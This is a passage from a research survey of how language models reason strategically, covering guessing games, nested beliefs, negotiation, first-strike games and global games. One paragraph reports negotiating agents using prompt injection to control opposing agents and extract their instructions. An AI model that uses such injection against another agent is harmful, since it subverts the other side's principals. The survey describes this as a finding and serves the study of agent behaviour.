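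The figures for the first game need careful interpretation. The estimate of zero steps for people seems implausible, and its 95% interval runs up to 1.09. When the rules left the number of players unspecified, the estimate for people was 3.01, higher than for every model except o1-preview. Claude Sonnet 4's estimate of 4.00 has an interval from 0 to 4.23. A high τ here also means little more than low guesses. It doesn't show that a model would have won against people, and the models with the highest τ would probably have guessed too low to win against Nagel's students.

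### Whether models remember the answer

As with bank runs, models may know the guessing game from textbooks and name 0 or 22 from memory. Some cite the literature. When Alekseenko and colleagues told Claude 3.5 Sonnet that its opponents were highly analytical, the model wrote that studies had found such players converging on the second or third level of reasoning. It chose 14, just below the third-level guess. Using recall this way is legitimate, since what people did in past games is good evidence of what they will do in the next. But answers based on recall are weak evidence of how the model would handle an unfamiliar game.

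Kader and Lee tested this by changing the multiplier from two-thirds to four-thirds, which moves the equilibrium to 100. The guesses at successive levels then rise from 50 to 66.7 and 88.9. Estimated depth fell to 0.95 for o1-preview and to zero for every other model. Kader and Lee suspect that the models had mostly seen versions in which the numbers go down. But people's estimated depth in the upward game was only 0.36, so that game may just be harder to work out.

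Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, cite stronger evidence of recall. In one study, models did far worse when random payoffs replaced those of well-known games. In another, models kept playing the famous solution after changes to the payoffs had made it wrong. Zhang and Sarkar also found that some existing tests can't measure depth of reasoning. In one negotiation game, a level-1 player claims whatever a level-0 player leaves, and a level-2 player claims whatever the level-1 player leaves. The level-2 player therefore makes the same claim as the level-0 player, so the game can't distinguish them.

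Their own games avoid both problems. Each depth of reasoning up to ten (nine in one game) has a different correct action, and none of the games has a published solution that a model could repeat. One is an 11–20 game with new numbers. Players ask for an amount from 50 to 70 and receive it, plus 24 if they ask for exactly two less than their opponent or 8 if they ask for exactly one less. In an all-pay auction, both bidders pay their bids but only the higher bidder gets the prize. In the Nash demand game, players claim shares of 20, and if the claims add up to more than 20, only the lower claimant is paid, and receives less than they claimed. In the new ring game, five players sit in a circle, and each gets a bonus for choosing a number exactly 3 below that of the neighbour on one side and a smaller bonus for choosing one exactly 7 above that of the neighbour on the other. The correct choices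 at successive levels are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13, so a model that keeps subtracting 3 goes wrong at the fourth step.

In one condition, Zhang and Sarkar told the model how deeply its opponent reasoned. In the other, the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past choices and had to work out the depth itself. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct actions, first for models that were told and then for those that had to infer:

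| | 11–20 (new numbers) | All-pay auction | Nash demand | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49 / 81 | 54 / 14 | 49 / 2 | 41 / 61 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91 / 91 | 93 / 10 | 84 / 1 | 86 / 64 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89 / 90 | 88 / 14 | 88 / 3 | 71 / 66 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 90 / 81 | 91 / 18 | 87 / 1 | 87 / 55 |

Qwen and DeepSeek could follow a chain of up to ten best responses in games they hadn't seen, and Gemma tended to fail only at levels 9 and 10, which is a good answer to the recall objection. Sonnet scored lower because it stopped too soon. Its individual steps were correct, but beyond level 4 it consistently played one level short. If an error of one level is allowed, it was right at least 91% of the time in every game.

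However, a model that is told the opponent's depth only has to calculate a reply, without forming beliefs about the opponent. Scores drop when models must infer the depth from past choices, and some of that drop comes from the scoring, although Zhang and Sarkar read it as a failure at the harder task of inference. The opponent's past choices were usually the best response for its level, but random noise sometimes led it to play something else, more often when the alternatives paid nearly as well. For example, an opponent nine steps deep in the 11–20 game would choose 52 without noise. Zhang and Sarkar count 50 as the right reply, but the models asked for 70 in 64 of 80 trials with opponents of that depth. By Zhang and Sarkar's noise formula, the opponent names 52 only about three-quarters of the time, so asking for 50 earns about 68 on average, whereas asking for 70 earns 70 for certain.

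The same problem is worse in the Nash demand game. Without noise, a level-1 opponent would claim 19, but the opponent here does so less than half the time and otherwise mostly claims a little less. Against such an opponent, a claim of about 15 earns nearly twice as much as the 18 that counts as correct. The near-zero scores therefore show that models didn't treat the opponent as a noiseless player of a fixed depth, but not that their replies were bad.

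Zhang and Sarkar checked whether a model inferring an opponent's depth of reasoning from past play wrote that the opponent was reasoning about the model's own choice, which amounts to a second-order belief. DeepSeek did this in 66% of trials and Sonnet in 6%. All four models were more accurate in the trials where they did this, and three were about twice as accurate, but those trials may also have been easier.

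### What models expect of people, and people of models

A player needs to know who its opponents are as well as how to reason about them. Alekseenko and colleagues repeated 16 published guessing experiments 50 times each with five models from 2024. Each model took the place of one human player, and the prompt described its opponents. Four of the models guessed lower numbers against conference audiences than against students, and lower against people with high scores on a test of reflective thinking than against those with low scores. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, mostly guessed around 40 regardless of its opponents.

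The four models' guesses were also lower than people's in most of the experiments, and Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that the models overestimate how sophisticated people are. But the human average isn't the number to aim for. The better comparison is with the winning number, which is the average times the multiplier:

| Opponents (multiplier) | People's average | Winning number | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 8B |
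|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagel's students (1/2) | 27.1 | 13.5 | 16.9 | 14.7 | 10.3 | 13.4 | 42.1 |
| Nagel's students (2/3) | 36.7 | 24.5 | 21.2 | 18.0 | 17.8 | 9.8 | 35.7 |
| First-year economics students (2/3) | 29.3 | 19.5 | 23.7 | 22.6 | 22.8 | 13.5 | 41.8 |
| Game theory conference (2/3) | 19.0 | 12.7 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 7.4 | 2.7 | 37.8 |

By this standard, the four models clearly expected too much of the game theorists, and Gemini expected too much of everyone except Nagel's students in the game with a multiplier of one-half. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude were fairly close against students, and even erred on the high side against the first-years. (Averages flatter the models somewhat. Gemini's guesses varied so much that an average close to the winning number hides many that were far from it.)

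These results are hard to interpret because the prompt also described the model as having the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents. Claude began one answer by saying that, as someone with a low score on the reflection test, it tends to go with its first instinct. A high guess against weak opponents may therefore come from the model playing a weak player rather than from its beliefs about the others. A cleaner test would leave out the role and score each guess against real people's guesses. *BehaviorBench* (2026) does something close to this by having models play against recorded rounds from MobLab, an online platform for economic games.

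Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, gave 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the same guessing game and changed only the description of the opponents. In 21 of them, typical guesses were lower when the opponents were described as AI models instead of humans, and the median fell from 20 to 0. Adding that the opponents were "like you" lowered guesses by only about one more point on average. The other seven, mostly older or smaller models, didn't adjust their guesses or adjusted them inconsistently. GPT-3.5 Turbo's typical guess was 50 in every version.

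Kim calls the adjustment self-awareness. A simpler explanation is that the models have picked up the idea that computers play the textbook solution and people don't. That idea is a reasonable guide to play. A guess of 20 falls between the winning numbers for Nagel's students and for the newspaper readers, and 0 does well in a group of models that also guess 0. But the belief about computers is right only as long as the other models share it. In a large group with a few players like GPT-3.5 Turbo, the winning number could be well above 0.

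People seem to hold a similar belief about models. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, paid 72 students to play in groups of three, first against other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. The average guess fell from 29 to 23, and the share of students naming 0 rose from 4.2% to 15.3%. Of the 11 who named 0 against the models, six said the models would be able to reason their way to 0. Most of the others expected the models to cooperate so that everyone could share the prize, although all three players would have shared it by naming the same number, whatever that number was.

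The students always faced the models last, so some of the change may come from practice. In one session, the matching game against people was the first task, and without that session the difference in averages shrinks to 4 points and is no longer statistically significant. The students also misjudged the models, as ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 both named 50. This did not hurt the students' results, because in a group of three with two players at 50, any lower guess wins, including 0.

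People don't show the same deference to AI in other games. In a Colonel Blotto game, players divide a fixed number of troops among several battlefields, and whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it. No single division is best, so players have to anticipate how others will divide their troops. *Not Yet* (2026) reports tournaments in which more than 200 people did better than a set of popular language models. The people's allocations were consistent with moderately deep reasoning, whereas many of the models used simple, stereotyped divisions. People hardly changed their approach when they faced models. They may well think AI is good at textbook puzzles in particular, or the guessing game may make it easier to act on a belief in AI's ability.

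### Adjusting over repeated rounds

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) argues that language models don't learn from their opponents' moves over repeated play, and instead retrieve a level of reasoning that their training has tied to the type of game and keep it. Teo tested six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. In a one-round guessing game, each size mostly guessed one or two numbers, while people's guesses spread over several levels of reasoning. The largest model guessed 44.4 at every setting of output randomness. In the other sizes, raising the randomness spread guesses around a model's usual number but didn't produce a mixture of shallow and deep players.

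The evidence that models keep their level comes from a different game. Four players each receive 20 tokens a round for ten rounds and can put any number of them into a common pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 to each player, so the group earns the most if everyone contributes everything, but each player earns the most by contributing nothing. People typically start by contributing about half their tokens and give 0.9 tokens less each round. Average contributions rose slightly for Qwen models of every size, and the largest model didn't hold back even when its instructions pointed out the final round.

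This doesn't quite establish that the models failed to update their beliefs. When Teo told the largest model what the others gave on average, it adjusted its contribution about as much as people do. Copies that all give similar amounts from the start have little to learn from one another, and a model inclined to cooperate may also keep giving at the end. Models do respond to results in repeated guessing games. All six models that Kader and Lee tested lowered their guesses over ten rounds against copies of themselves, and five of them ended close to 0. Lu found the same over six rounds for GPT-4 and three other early models.

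Teo's models were also small and dated from 2024. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, tested larger ones in games where a player has to keep adjusting. They compared 251 people with 2,099 agents, each a separate run of one of four language models. In the first game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The people and the language models played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that tracked the employee's habits and anticipated how the employee would react to the program's own habits. The statistical model that best fitted people's choices was one in which players think about how their choices influence the opponent's next move. It fitted better than a model of pure trial-and-error learning, which is roughly what a Q-learning agent does.

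GPT-5 earned 26.6 points a round, not significantly different from people. GPT-4.1 earned 18.5, DeepSeek 18.0 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 14.2, all well below people. Sohail and colleagues then asked the three weaker models to predict the employer's move before each choice. Their earnings rose to 27.8, 25.1 and 22.4, which brought GPT-4.1 level with people. GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance, but DeepSeek did no better than chance and Gemini did worse, so accurate prediction probably doesn't explain those two models' gains. The prompt may have helped by making them less predictable. Groups that switched between working and shirking more often also earned more.

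The second game was rock-paper-scissors, with letters replacing the usual names so that the models couldn't rely on habits from the original. Each player played 40 rounds against each of three programs: one that didn't reason about its opponent, one that reasoned one step ahead and one that reasoned two steps ahead. GPT-5 reasoned more deeply against the deeper programs rather than staying at one fixed level, and it did better than people overall. However, the people had at most three seconds for each choice, which may have limited how many steps they could take.

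## Modelling an opponent who models you, in theory and in negotiation

A player in a one-round guessing game only has to judge how deeply the others reason. In a negotiation, each agent also watches the other's moves and revises its beliefs about the other, so each has to keep track of beliefs that its own moves are changing.

### A model inside a model

The usual starting point is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem in which an agent can't see the state of the world directly. The agent assigns each possible state a probability, updates the probabilities after every observation, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward over time. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) extends this to several agents with the interactive POMDP, in which a state consists of the physical situation and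 a model of the other agent, including its beliefs and goals. Such a model is closely related to Harsanyi's types.

Their example has two agents facing two doors, with a tiger behind one and gold behind the other. An agent can open a door or listen for a growl, which comes from the correct side 85% of the time. Suppose A and B each listen once, and A hears a growl on the left. A should then hold these beliefs about the tiger and about what B heard:

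| | B heard a growl on the left | B heard a growl on the right |
|---|---|---|
| **Tiger on the left** | 72% | 13% |
| **Tiger on the right** | 2% | 13% |

A is 85% sure that the tiger is on the left, but only about 75% sure that B thinks so too. A needs to predict when B will be confident enough to open a door, because the tiger moves to a random door whenever either agent opens one, which makes earlier growls useless. After each round, A works out what B would do under each belief B might hold, what B would then hear, and how B would revise its belief. A then adjusts these probabilities based on what A itself heard.

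So far B doesn't think about A. To let it do so, A's model of B must contain a model of A, and this nesting has to stop somewhere. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) builds the states of agent i from the bottom up:

IS(i, 0) = S

IS(i, l) = S × M(j, l − 1)

Here S is the set of physical states, and M(j, l − 1) is the set of models of agent j nested one level less deeply. A level-0 agent does not model other agents and treats their actions as noise in its environment, much as a Q-learning agent does. Each higher level builds on the one below it, as in level-k models.

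The computation required grows quickly with depth. To predict B, A has to solve B's planning problem once for every model of B that it considers, and each of those solutions requires solving A's problem as B might see it. With M models at each level and a depth of l, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi estimate that this is equivalent to solving about M^l ordinary POMDPs, and even one can be hard to solve. With ten models per level, there are ten problems at depth one and a thousand at depth three.

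An agent can save most of the work of modelling an opponent who models it by fixing the strategy for each level in advance and learning only the opponent's level. *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) does this with the Poisson distribution from the cognitive hierarchy model. If the agent starts with an estimated average depth of a/b and then sees m moves at levels k₁ to kₘ, its new estimate is (a + k₁ + … + kₘ)/(b + m). For example, if a is 3 and b is 2, four moves at levels 2, 3, 3 and 2 raise the estimate from 1.5 to 13/6, or about 2.2. The method needs moves that reveal their level, as guesses in a well-designed guessing game do, but an offer in a negotiation usually fits several levels. Zhu and colleagues leave experiments to later work. *K-Level Reasoning* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2025) uses recursive prompting to produce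 a similar hierarchy of levels with language models.

### The regress and the grain of truth

Two agents that each stop at a finite level can't both be right about each other. If A and B are both at level 2, each assumes that the other is at level 1 or below, so neither has the real opponent among its models. Experience can't correct this, because Bayes' rule multiplies each model's probability by how well that model predicted the evidence, and a probability of zero stays zero.

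*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives a condition under which agents learn to predict each other. The agents play the same game repeatedly, and each knows its own payoffs and best-responds to its beliefs about the other's strategy. If each agent's beliefs give some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other is really using (a "grain of truth"), the agents eventually predict each other accurately, and their play approaches an equilibrium of the repeated game.

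This condition is hard to meet because B's strategy depends on what B believes about A. For A's prior to include B's strategy, it must include the best response to B's prior, which must likewise include the best response to A's. The agents therefore need a set of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same set.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example of a small set of strategies that meets the grain of truth condition. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting in any single round, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player thinks the other will cooperate until some round t or until someone defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever. A player with these beliefs does best to cooperate until it expects the other to defect soon, and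 then to defect forever. This strategy is also in the set, so each player gives some probability to the strategy the other actually uses, which is the grain of truth. The players end up either always cooperating or always defecting.

This no longer holds if we add tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. An agent might defect early because it expects betrayal, and then discover that it is facing tit-for-tat. Its best move may now be to resume cooperating while the other is still retaliating, but no strategy in the enlarged set does that.

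Some games seem to rule out mutual prediction. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. If both players could confidently predict each other's next move, the one about to lose would switch, and one prediction would be wrong. The only stable prediction is that each side is equally likely. But an agent that only maximises its payoff has no reason to randomise in exactly that proportion. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, showed that in some very simple games with private information, rational players almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately.

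Leike and colleagues found a much larger set that works, using a reflective oracle. A program can query the oracle about whether some program, possibly itself, will output 1 with a probability above a given number. If the oracle's answers were always fixed, a program could create a contradiction by querying which output it is more likely to give and then giving the other. In that case the oracle answers at random, with even odds, so both outputs are equally likely and either answer is acceptable. The set can then contain every strategy that an ordinary computer can carry out, along with the best responses to beliefs about the set.

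No real agent can use this as it stands, because the oracle is only "limit computable", which means a program can get ever closer to its answers but can never tell how close it is. The result shows that mutually consistent beliefs are possible, but it doesn't show that a negotiating agent could compute them.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, say in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) that the 2016 proof also did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply the missing proof. The 2016 paper concentrated on agents that don't know the rules of the game. A grain of truth is not enough for these agents, because an agent may avoid an action that its prior makes look disastrous and so never find out that the prior was wrong. A negotiator that expects any tough offer to end the talks has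 the same problem. Leike and colleagues got around it with Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks one hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. Agents that do this explore enough to approach an equilibrium.

### Why greater depth can make coordination worse

For agents that stop at a finite depth, how deeply it is useful to reason depends on the partner's depth. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, using agents built on Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model, with depths of 0, 1 or 2, similar to the levels in level-k models. The researchers fixed each agent's depth by having the model simulate the partner the required number of times, so the experiment shows the effect of depth but not what depth a model would choose.

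In the simplest task, two agents choose A or B for 15 rounds. Both get 5 points if their choices differ and nothing if they match, and each sees only what its partner chose in the previous round. They start with matching choices. In the other tasks, two agents had to cross a small grid without blocking each other, or cook and deliver soup together. The table gives averages over 30 runs, with ranges where swapping the agents' roles changed the result:

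| Depths | Choosing differently (points out of 75) | Crossing a grid (steps, limit 30) | Cooking (steps, limit 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 6 | 44 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 6 | 49–51 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 23 | 96 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 30 | 84 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 28–30 | 95–99 |

In the first task, a depth-0 agent switches to B when it sees that its partner chose A. A depth-1 agent expects its partner to switch, so it stays put. A depth-2 agent expects its partner to stay put, so it switches. Two agents coordinate only if one switches and the other stays.

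Mu and colleagues conclude that agents' depths should differ by one. By the same logic, though, a depth-3 agent would stay put and so coordinate perfectly with a depth-0 agent, despite being wrong about how its partner reasons. With only two choices, agents coordinate when the difference in their depths is odd, so a depth-2 agent fails with a depth-0 partner.

An agent that meets an unknown partner could try to learn the partner's depth. Mu and colleagues built agents that predict the partner's move at each of the three depths and track which predictions were right. One version always uses the depth with the best record. It scored 70 to 75 points with every fixed partner but 0 with a copy of itself, because both copies adjusted in the same way at the same time. The other version chooses among the depths at random, favouring those with better records. It scored 68 with a copy of itself, because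 the randomness sooner or later makes the two copies act differently.

In the cooking task, both versions mostly classified a partner trained by reinforcement learning as depth 0. That fits an agent that learns from rewards without modelling other agents, although depth-0 and depth-2 agents sometimes make the same moves.

Depth mattered less when Mu and colleagues added a third choice and made the model's output more random. Pairs that had scored 0 averaged 41 to 66 points, while pairs one level apart averaged 47 to 74. With three choices, two differ from whatever the partner picks, so agents can succeed without predicting each other exactly. Many business negotiations probably resemble this version more than the first, since more than one deal would suit both sides.

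### Testing whether models can follow nested beliefs

An agent can't model its opponent well if it loses track of who knows what. Researchers test this in language models with short stories. In Hi-ToM, a 2023 benchmark, characters move objects between containers, leave the room and tell each other things in private. The questions range from where an object really is to where one character thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth thinks it is, which is a fourth-order belief.

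RecToM, the method in *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026), reached 100% on Hi-ToM. A language model first turns each story into a list of events and the situation after each one. The method keeps only what the first character could observe, and assumes that characters go on believing what they last saw until they learn otherwise. It builds the second character's view from inside the first character's view, and so on down the chain. The model then only has to say where the object is in the innermost view.

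With RecToM, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 answered all 400 questions correctly. Without it, GPT-5.4 reasoning step by step got 78% right overall and 71% on fourth-order questions. RecToM used about eleven times as much text per question. It also relied on the task's explicit rules about who can observe what, and negotiators don't have such rules.

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the number of beliefs named in a question is a poor measure of its difficulty. Suppose Amy and Ben watch each other watch someone put a cake in a cupboard. "Where does Amy think the cake is?" names one belief and "Where does Amy think Ben thinks the cake is?" names two, but the same event answers both. If Amy then secretly sees someone move the cake to the fridge, she thinks it is in the fridge but that Ben still thinks it is in the cupboard, so the two answers now depend on different events.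 The "effective order" of a question is the number of different events needed to settle the successive beliefs in the chain.

By this measure, only 3 of Hi-ToM's 120 fourth-order questions have an effective order of four, and 89 have an effective order of one or two. For 85% of the 120, the correct answer is also the object's real location or the answer to a shorter version of the question, so a model can often get these questions right while ignoring some of the characters.

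You et al. wrote new stories in which every belief in the chain depends on a different event. Four leading models, answering without extended reasoning, averaged 73.5% on first-order questions and 20.0% on fourth-order ones. The best of them, GPT-6 Sol, fell from 92% to 32.5%. When the models could reason at length, their average on fourth-order questions was 60.5%. Much of the weakness therefore came from answering quickly. People got only 6.7% of the fourth-order questions right, but they weren't allowed to reread the stories.

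The team also ran RecToM on Hi-ToM with models it chose itself and got between 61% and 80%, well short of 100%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because Lei and colleagues used 400 selected questions and You and colleagues used all 600. Hi-ToM also includes each question in two formats, and the two official answers differ for 138 of the 600, so some of the difference in scores may come from the answer key.

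### Beliefs that don't reach the action

A model that tracks an opponent's beliefs correctly may still not act on them. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) compared the apparent beliefs of three open-weight models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B) with their actions in repeated two-choice games, a simplified form of poker, and The Chameleon, a party game in which one player bluffs about knowing a secret word.

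The researchers trained a simple statistical model to read the language model's beliefs from its internal activations, without asking for them. In four of five tests, these readings were more accurate than the beliefs the models stated when asked. Tests that rely on a model's own account of its beliefs can therefore understate what it has worked out.

The researchers then altered the activations to make a model "believe" something else, and checked whether its choices moved towards those it made when the belief was true. This happened in about 70% of trials in the two-choice games, compared with 50% expected by chance, and in about 50% for gpt-oss in poker. Writing the belief into the prompt changed the models' choices more but didn't consistently improve their payoffs.

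One reason was that the models preferred whichever action the prompt listed first. A model often gave the best response to its beliefs about its opponent a probability above 90% when that action was listed first, but was much less likely to choose it when it was listed second. As the rounds went on, the models also gave new evidence too little weight, which would make them vulnerable to an opponent that changes its behaviour late in a negotiation.

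The two-choice games tested snap decisions by fairly small models, which had to answer with one letter and no written reasoning. Reading a model's internal state can also pick up information that the model holds but never uses. Asking a model for an explicit prediction first can raise its earnings, as in the inspection game of Sohail and colleagues.

### A price that depends on the buyer's beliefs

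In bargaining, a seller's best price can depend on what it thinks the buyer believes. Suppose an item is worth 100 to a buyer, and both sides know this. The item cost the seller 20, but the buyer thinks it may have cost 60. The seller names a price. The buyer can accept it or spend 10 to make one final counter-offer, which the seller accepts if it covers the item's cost.

A counter-offer of 60 always succeeds and leaves the buyer with 40 before the cost of haggling. A counter-offer of 20 succeeds only if the seller's cost is 20, but then leaves the buyer with 80. So the lower offer is better if the buyer thinks the seller's cost is less than 50% likely to be 60.

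| Buyer's probability that the cost is 60 | Best counter-offer | Average gain after haggling | Highest price it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| 75% | 60 | 30 | 70 |

The seller's cost is 20 in both rows, yet it can charge 20 more when the buyer thinks the cost is probably high. If the seller doesn't know which kind of buyer it faces, it needs a second-order belief, the probability r that the buyer is the one in the bottom row. A price of 50 is sure to sell and earns 30. A price of 70 earns 50 from the bottom-row buyer, but with the other buyer the seller has to settle for a counter-offer of 20 and earns nothing. The seller should therefore ask 70 if 50r is more than 30, that is, if r is above 60%.

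This assumes that the buyer learns nothing from the price. A more careful buyer would notice that a seller with a cost of 60 would never ask 50, so a price of 50 reveals a cost of 20. It would then know that a counter-offer of 20 would succeed, leaving it with 70 after haggling, so it would accept no price above 30. The seller can ask this buyer for 30 and earn 10, or ask for 70 and still earn 50r, because a high-cost seller might also ask 70. It should now ask 70 whenever r is above 20%. If r is 40%, the seller should ask 50 if the buyer learns nothing from the price and 70 if the buyer uses the price to infer the seller's cost.

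The regress appears when r is below 20%. If the buyer expects a low-cost seller to ask 30, it will take a price of 70 as proof of a high cost and accept it. But then a low-cost seller should ask 70. An equilibrium is possible only if the seller is unpredictable. In one such equilibrium, a low-cost seller asks 70 a third of the time and 30 otherwise.

The GPT-5.1 buyers that Erlei and Meub tested, which overlooked the sellers' incentives, behaved more like the buyer that takes prices at face value.

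*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), by Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, describes a much larger experiment with agents that bargain in words. People in an international competition wrote prompts for negotiating agents, and the organisers ran more than 180,000 negotiations between the agents across several scenarios. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, and dominant agents were especially good at claiming a larger share of the value. Expressing gratitude and asking questions, both signs of warmth, were associated with reaching more deals.

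Some agents concealed information strategically, and some used prompt injection, in which one agent's message contains instructions meant to control the other. An agent that can extract its opponent's instructions doesn't need to infer anything from prices. In the example above, the seller loses the higher price if its cost leaks. The findings on warmth are associations between style and results, so they don't show whether warmth worked by changing what the other agent believed.

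### Messages before an attack

When either side can end a relationship by striking first, an agent may attack solely because it fears that the other is about to. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had pairs of language-model agents choose in each period whether to attack or do nothing. Any attack ended the game. From best to worst, the outcomes for each agent were attacking alone, neither attacking, both attacking, and being attacked while doing nothing. The agents did not know that the game would stop after ten periods.

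In a single period, attacking is better whatever the other agent does, so an agent's beliefs about the other don't affect its choice. Holding back makes sense only for an agent that values later periods and expects the other to hold back too. The other agent will hold back only if it expects the same in return.

Four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini) each played 20 games per condition. Attacks ended 65% of games in the basic version and 81% with three agents. When the agents knew there would be exactly ten periods, attacks ended every game, usually in the first period. Many agents reasoned that both sides would attack in the last period, so there was no reason to wait until then, or until the period before that, and so on back to the start.

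Letting agents post public messages reduced the share of games that ended in an attack to 42.5%. The counts show which attacks disappeared:

| | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents attacked | 27 | 7 |
| One agent attacked | 25 | 27 |
| Nobody attacked | 28 | 46 |

When there were messages, mutual attacks became much rarer, but one-sided attacks did not. More agents held back, so the share of peaceful agents that were attacked still fell, from 31% to 23%.

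Chupilkin credits the improvement to signalling and reciprocity, but the timing doesn't fit this well. Agents could read each other's messages only from the second period on, and 33 of the 34 attacks in the message condition came in the first. Games that got through the first period without an attack nearly always stayed peaceful, with or without messages. The decline in attacks therefore happened almost entirely before either agent had read anything. The prospect of talking may have led agents to expect restraint, or the mention of a public channel may have made the situation sound more cooperative.

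Agents also used the messages to justify attacking. One GPT-5 agent wrote, "Given these payoffs, ATTACK strictly dominates DO_NOTHING. I'm attacking now." The message accompanied the attack, so the other agent could not have used it as a warning. GPT-5 agents argued for attack or pre-emption in nearly half of their messages. In another 29%, they proposed rules for keeping the peace, such as announcing any attack one period in advance.

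The effect of messages also differed greatly between models. Messages lowered the share of games ending in an attack by 45 percentage points for GPT-5 Mini and 40 for Gemini, but by only 5 for GPT-5. Claude Sonnet never attacked in either condition, so messages could not lower its share.

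## Global games and how private doubt selects one outcome

A negotiator can model its one opponent, but a speculator or depositor may face thousands of others and can't model each one. Global games are one way to predict what such a crowd will do. A global game is a coordination game in which each agent receives its own slightly noisy private signal of the fundamental. Even a little noise can leave only one equilibrium in a game that would otherwise have two.

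### A regime that falls if enough people attack

The standard example is a regime that survives or collapses depending on how many people attack it. Angeletos (2004), in *Morris-Shin and Global Games*, applies it to police facing a riot, a central bank defending an exchange rate, a bank facing its depositors, and a borrower whose lenders may refuse to renew their loans.

The regime has strength θ and falls if the share of agents attacking it is at least θ. An attacker's payoff is 1 − c if the regime falls and −c if it survives, where c is between 0 and 1. An agent that doesn't attack gets 0.

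Suppose everyone knows θ. If θ is 0 or less, the regime falls even if nobody attacks, so everyone attacks. If θ is above 1, it survives even if everyone attacks, so nobody does. In between there are two equilibria. Agents that expect everyone to attack will attack, and the regime falls. Agents that expect nobody to attack will stay out, and it survives. (The mutual fund that Anand and colleagues gave to AI investors has a middle range of this kind.)

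### How the reasoning spreads inward

Now suppose that no agent sees θ. Each agent instead sees a private signal x, which is θ plus an error of its own. The errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The agents start with a flat prior, so they consider every value of θ equally likely. An agent with signal x then believes that θ is normally distributed around x, also with standard deviation σ.

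In this example, attacking costs 0.4 and σ is 0.1. An agent should attack if it thinks the regime has at least a 40% chance of falling.

Agents with very low signals should attack whatever the others do. The regime falls by itself if θ is 0 or less, and an agent with a signal of 0.025 gives that a 40% chance, so anyone with a lower signal should attack. The other agents can work this out and count on those attacks. If θ is 0.135, 13.5% of agents have signals below 0.025, which is just enough to bring the regime down. The regime therefore also falls at any lower θ. An agent with a signal of 0.16 sees a 40% chance that θ is 0.135 or less, so everyone with a signal below 0.16 should attack, and this creates still more attackers to count on.

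The same reasoning works downwards from high values of θ. A regime with strength θ above 1 survives even if everyone attacks, so agents with signals above 1.025 should stay out. If they stay out, an attack can't bring down a regime stronger than 0.90, so agents with signals above 0.92 should stay out too.

| Rounds of reasoning | Attack if the signal is below | Stay out if the signal is above |
|---|---|---|
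| 1 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| No limit | 0.625 | 0.625 |

The two boundaries meet at 0.625. The only strategy left is to attack if the signal is below 0.625 and stay out if it is above. If θ is 0.6, exactly 60% of agents have signals below 0.625 and attack, so 0.6 is the greatest strength at which the regime falls. At 0.55, 77% of agents attack and the regime falls, while at 0.65, 40% attack and it survives.

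An agent with a signal of 0.5 is practically certain that the regime would survive if nobody attacked. The peaceful equilibrium still fails, because this certainty weakens at higher orders of belief. Suppose errors can never exceed 0.05, and every agent has a signal of exactly 0.5. Then everyone knows that θ is positive, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on for five levels, but not for a sixth. Doubts at these higher levels start the reasoning in the table.

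### What the marginal agent believes

A quicker way to find the threshold is to work out what an agent believes about the others when its signal is exactly at the cutoff. With a flat prior, the agent's signal doesn't help it guess whether its own error is high or low compared with everyone else's. The agent therefore considers every share of attackers, from none to all, equally likely.

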